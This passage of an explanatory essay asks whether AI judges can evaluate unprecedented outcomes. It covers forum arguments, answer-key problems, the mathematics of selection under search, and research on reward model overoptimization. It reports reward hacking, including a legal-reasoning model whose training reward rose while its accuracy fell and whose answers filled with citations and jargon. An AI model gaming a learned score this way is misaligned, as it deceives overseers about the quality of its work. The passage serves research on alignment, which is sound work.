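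Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that beliefs and preferences might differ. He said reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because the faulty reasoning behind them tends to cause mistakes elsewhere, but an AI with bad preferences can still be excellent at astrophysics. Another participant objected that training can penalise bad preferences as well as false beliefs if developers include enough examples of right and wrong behaviour.

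Most of this exchange is about an AI's goals rather than how well it judges, but Bensinger's point partly applies to judgment too. If a model wrongly forecasts that a policy will reduce poverty, people will eventually see that poverty has not fallen. But only people can correct a model that forecasts the effects accurately and wrongly calls them good, and they have not yet judged outcomes of that kind.

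A commenter called Vaniver agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at extracting human preferences, but argued that the standard has to rise as AI systems gain power. Vaniver also pointed out that moral skill depends on the role, since a good neighbour may be a bad judge or general, and that people have thought very little about how to use nearly unlimited power well.

Another commenter, hairyfigment, considered asking a model what people would want if they were much smarter. People use the word "smarter" inconsistently, so the model would have to guess the intended meaning "for cases which have mostly never existed".

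Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, proposed training a model only on text written before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it arrives at ideas that researchers developed later. One such idea is to aim for what people would want on reflection instead of trying to list good outcomes directly. Soares considered this only a tangential test of the relevant ability, but it is one of the few concrete proposals in the discussion for testing whether a model can reason about values beyond its training data.

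Barnett doubted that safety requires better than human moral judgment, and asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike power would destroy the world. However, Barnett conceded that a human-level specification of values might have "weird bugs" when a system optimizes it to the extreme. This narrows the disagreement, because both sides can accept that models judge ordinary outcomes about as well as people do and still disagree about whether those judgments would remain reliable under heavy optimization.

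### Tests without an answer key

Effective robustness compares a model's OOD accuracy with a prediction, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answers for the new data. Checking that the new questions are not simply harder also requires human scores on both datasets. Neither correct answers nor human scores are available for judgments about unprecedented outcomes.

Even a complete set of today's opinions might be the wrong answer key. Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" aims at what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Suppose that reflection would reverse 20% of today's majority verdicts on a set of yes-or-no questions. The first three models in the table make errors unrelated to which verdicts would reverse, while the fourth correctly predicts every reversal.

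| Model | Agreement with today's verdicts | Agreement with verdicts after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 68% |
| Better | 90% | 74% |
| Nearly perfect today | 99% | 79% |
| Foresees every reversal | 80% | 100% |

Among the first three models, higher accuracy on today's labels brings higher accuracy after reflection, as expected from the argument for extension, but no such model can exceed 80%. The fourth model ties for last on today's labels. A developer with only those labels could not distinguish it from the ordinary model, and using them to train it further would teach it to repeat the verdicts that reflection would reverse.

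The right verdict may also change because the outcome changes the people who judge it. A society that has lived with a technology for fifty years may approve of it from experience or just from habit. In the notation used earlier, p(y | x) would change over time, and more data could not show which version a model should learn. Someone who believes that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's approval can say the target stays fixed, but still has no labelled examples of it.

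### What partial substitutes can show

As a substitute, researchers could train a model on text from before a controversy was settled, then compare its verdicts with later opinion. In vitro fertilisation would be a suitable case because it drew wide moral objections before the first birth in 1978 and later became routine. Unlike tests on current labels, such a test can show whether a model anticipates changes in human judgment.

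But few good cases exist. With 30 cases, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The cases would also be a biased sample, because they include only questions that people managed to settle. The training data would have to exclude all later text, and later opinion may also be mistaken.

Expert panels can judge hypothetical outcomes. If one panel provides the labels and a second answers the same questions, the second panel's score is a human benchmark. A model that agrees with the first panel as often as the second panel does predicts expert opinion about as well as other experts do. However, the experts have not lived through the outcome either, and a mistake they share with the model would be scored as correct. Asking the same panel again after months of discussion would at least show how often careful people change their minds.

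Consistency checks don't require labels. If a model gives different verdicts on two descriptions of the same outcome, at least one verdict must be wrong. If this happens for a share f of the pairs, the model's average error rate across both descriptions is at least f/2. When the disputes were retold in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts changed, so the error rate would be at least about 13.7% if the retelling didn't change the correct verdict.

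Consistency checks can't set an upper limit on a model's errors, because a model that condemned every outcome would be perfectly consistent. A model that fails them can be ruled out as a judge of unprecedented outcomes, but passing is only weak evidence that its judgments are good.

### Choosing the best of many options

Average accuracy matters less when someone uses a judge to search. Suppose a planner draws N options at random and picks the one that the judge scores highest. Suppose also that a share e of all possible options are bad but the judge rates them above every sound one. The planner picks a sound option only if none of the overrated ones turns up, which has a probability of (1 - e)^N. The probability of a bad choice is therefore

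1 - (1 - e)^N.

| Share of options badly overrated | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |

Improving the judge lowers the risk, but a wider search can easily cancel the improvement. Halving the share of overrated options from 2% to 1% lowers the risk at N = 100 from 87% to 63%, but if the planner then considers 200 options, the risk returns to 87%. To keep the risk near 5%, a planner could consider only about 5 options when 1% are badly overrated, or about 500 when 0.01% are.

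The calculation applies only to errors that put bad options at the top, so the share e is not the same as the judge's overall error rate. A judge that often confuses two good options may never rate a terrible one highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case of a harmless error, in which a judge scores every option too high by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, so search does no damage.

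Such errors are probably more likely when outcomes are unprecedented, because a wide search turns up unusual options, and a judge has received the least correction on those.

### What happens when models optimize a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in preference models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used labels from a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized responses against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

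As optimization increased, the proxy's score kept rising, but the original model's score rose at first and then fell. For the best of n responses, they fitted the original model's score as

R(d) = d(α - βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimized distributions of responses. The constant α captures the early gain and β the later damage. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

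Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Halving β with α fixed doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. These results support extending the trends to judgments about unprecedented outcomes, because Gao and colleagues attribute most of the later damage to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

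They also acknowledge that the experiment could not include any difference between what raters choose and what people actually want, because the original model's score was correct by definition. That difference may be the larger problem for unprecedented outcomes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods, which use no separate preference model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so this result also favours larger models.

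However, preference models that score better on held-out comparisons don't always work better for training an assistant. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes preference models that reason before scoring a response. They consistently did better on validation tests than models that gave only an answer, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained an assistant against them.

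The damage can also begin early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's training reward rose from -0.350 to -0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen 43 points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

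### How much more preference data helps

More human comparisons should make a preference model harder to exploit, but the gains may come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that, in a simplified setting, the improvement in true quality cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

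They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human raters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They advise letting K grow about as fast as log(pM), because optimizing less wastes some of the data and optimizing more risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

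The theorem assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. Real models generalise from one response to another, and the argument that the trends extend to judgments about unprecedented outcomes depends on this.

A stronger warning rests on a similar assumption. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed score over outcomes. They proved that, to keep the expected result above a safety threshold V, the score must contain at least

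(1/a) · KL(V ‖ v)

bits of information about what the designer wants. In this formula, a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable specific outcome, and v is a number slightly above the value that results from optimizing an arbitrary score. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v.

If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a = 0.000001, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is small compared with the text used in pretraining. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be vastly larger, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of fallback outcomes.

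The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Someone who accepts the argument for extension will reject this assumption, since a model that has learned what suffering is can recognise it in a situation nobody has described. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could be just as large under this theorem, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Whether their warning applies to language models therefore depends largely on how far value concepts generalise, which is the question in dispute.

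### Whether people can contain the errors

The selection problem is less serious if the worst errors are rare, if people can detect them, or if people limit the search. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, found support for all three on tasks with checkable answers. They tested 13 preference models on five tasks (65 combinations), with 32 responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code.

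A check on half of the labelled data predicted where a smaller N would help on the other half, with an AUROC of 0.98. On the six bad combinations, a limit on N chosen this way raised the share of correct answers by 9 points over picking the best of 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the problem almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.97, so a judge's average accuracy also helps predict how it will behave under search.

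Even a large preference model could do worse than random selection. One of the six combinations used a preference model with 340 billion parameters, and the program it ranked highest out of 32 was correct 7.6 percentage points less often than one picked at random.

Gui and colleagues also showed that the effect of a wider search depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. If true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality, a wider search keeps improving the result when the errors follow a bell curve. When very large errors are common enough, the result eventually falls back to that of a random choice. It can fall even lower if the errors are instead largest for the worst options. In one simulation of this last case, the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but its choices still got worse beyond a certain N.

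The check requires labelled results, which unprecedented outcomes lack, and its results don't cover searches wider than the one tested. A fault confined to the top 0.01% of scores would affect about 0.3% of choices at N = 32 but 63% at N = 10,000. Without labels, a system could pass unfamiliar options to people, but models' confidence has not reliably shown which inputs are unfamiliar.

Limiting the search does not require labeling each outcome, but someone still has to choose the limit. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, even a little information about the designer's wishes can improve on an uninformed choice if the agent optimizes weakly enough. The theorem does not specify how weakly the agent must optimize in practice, and a tight limit also reduces the benefit of search.

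They also suggest that an agent keep learning what people want as it acts. It could ask about uncertain outcomes and accept corrections as the effects appear, so that unprecedented outcomes gradually become familiar. This would supply some of the missing labels, but only where people can notice a mistake in time to reverse it.
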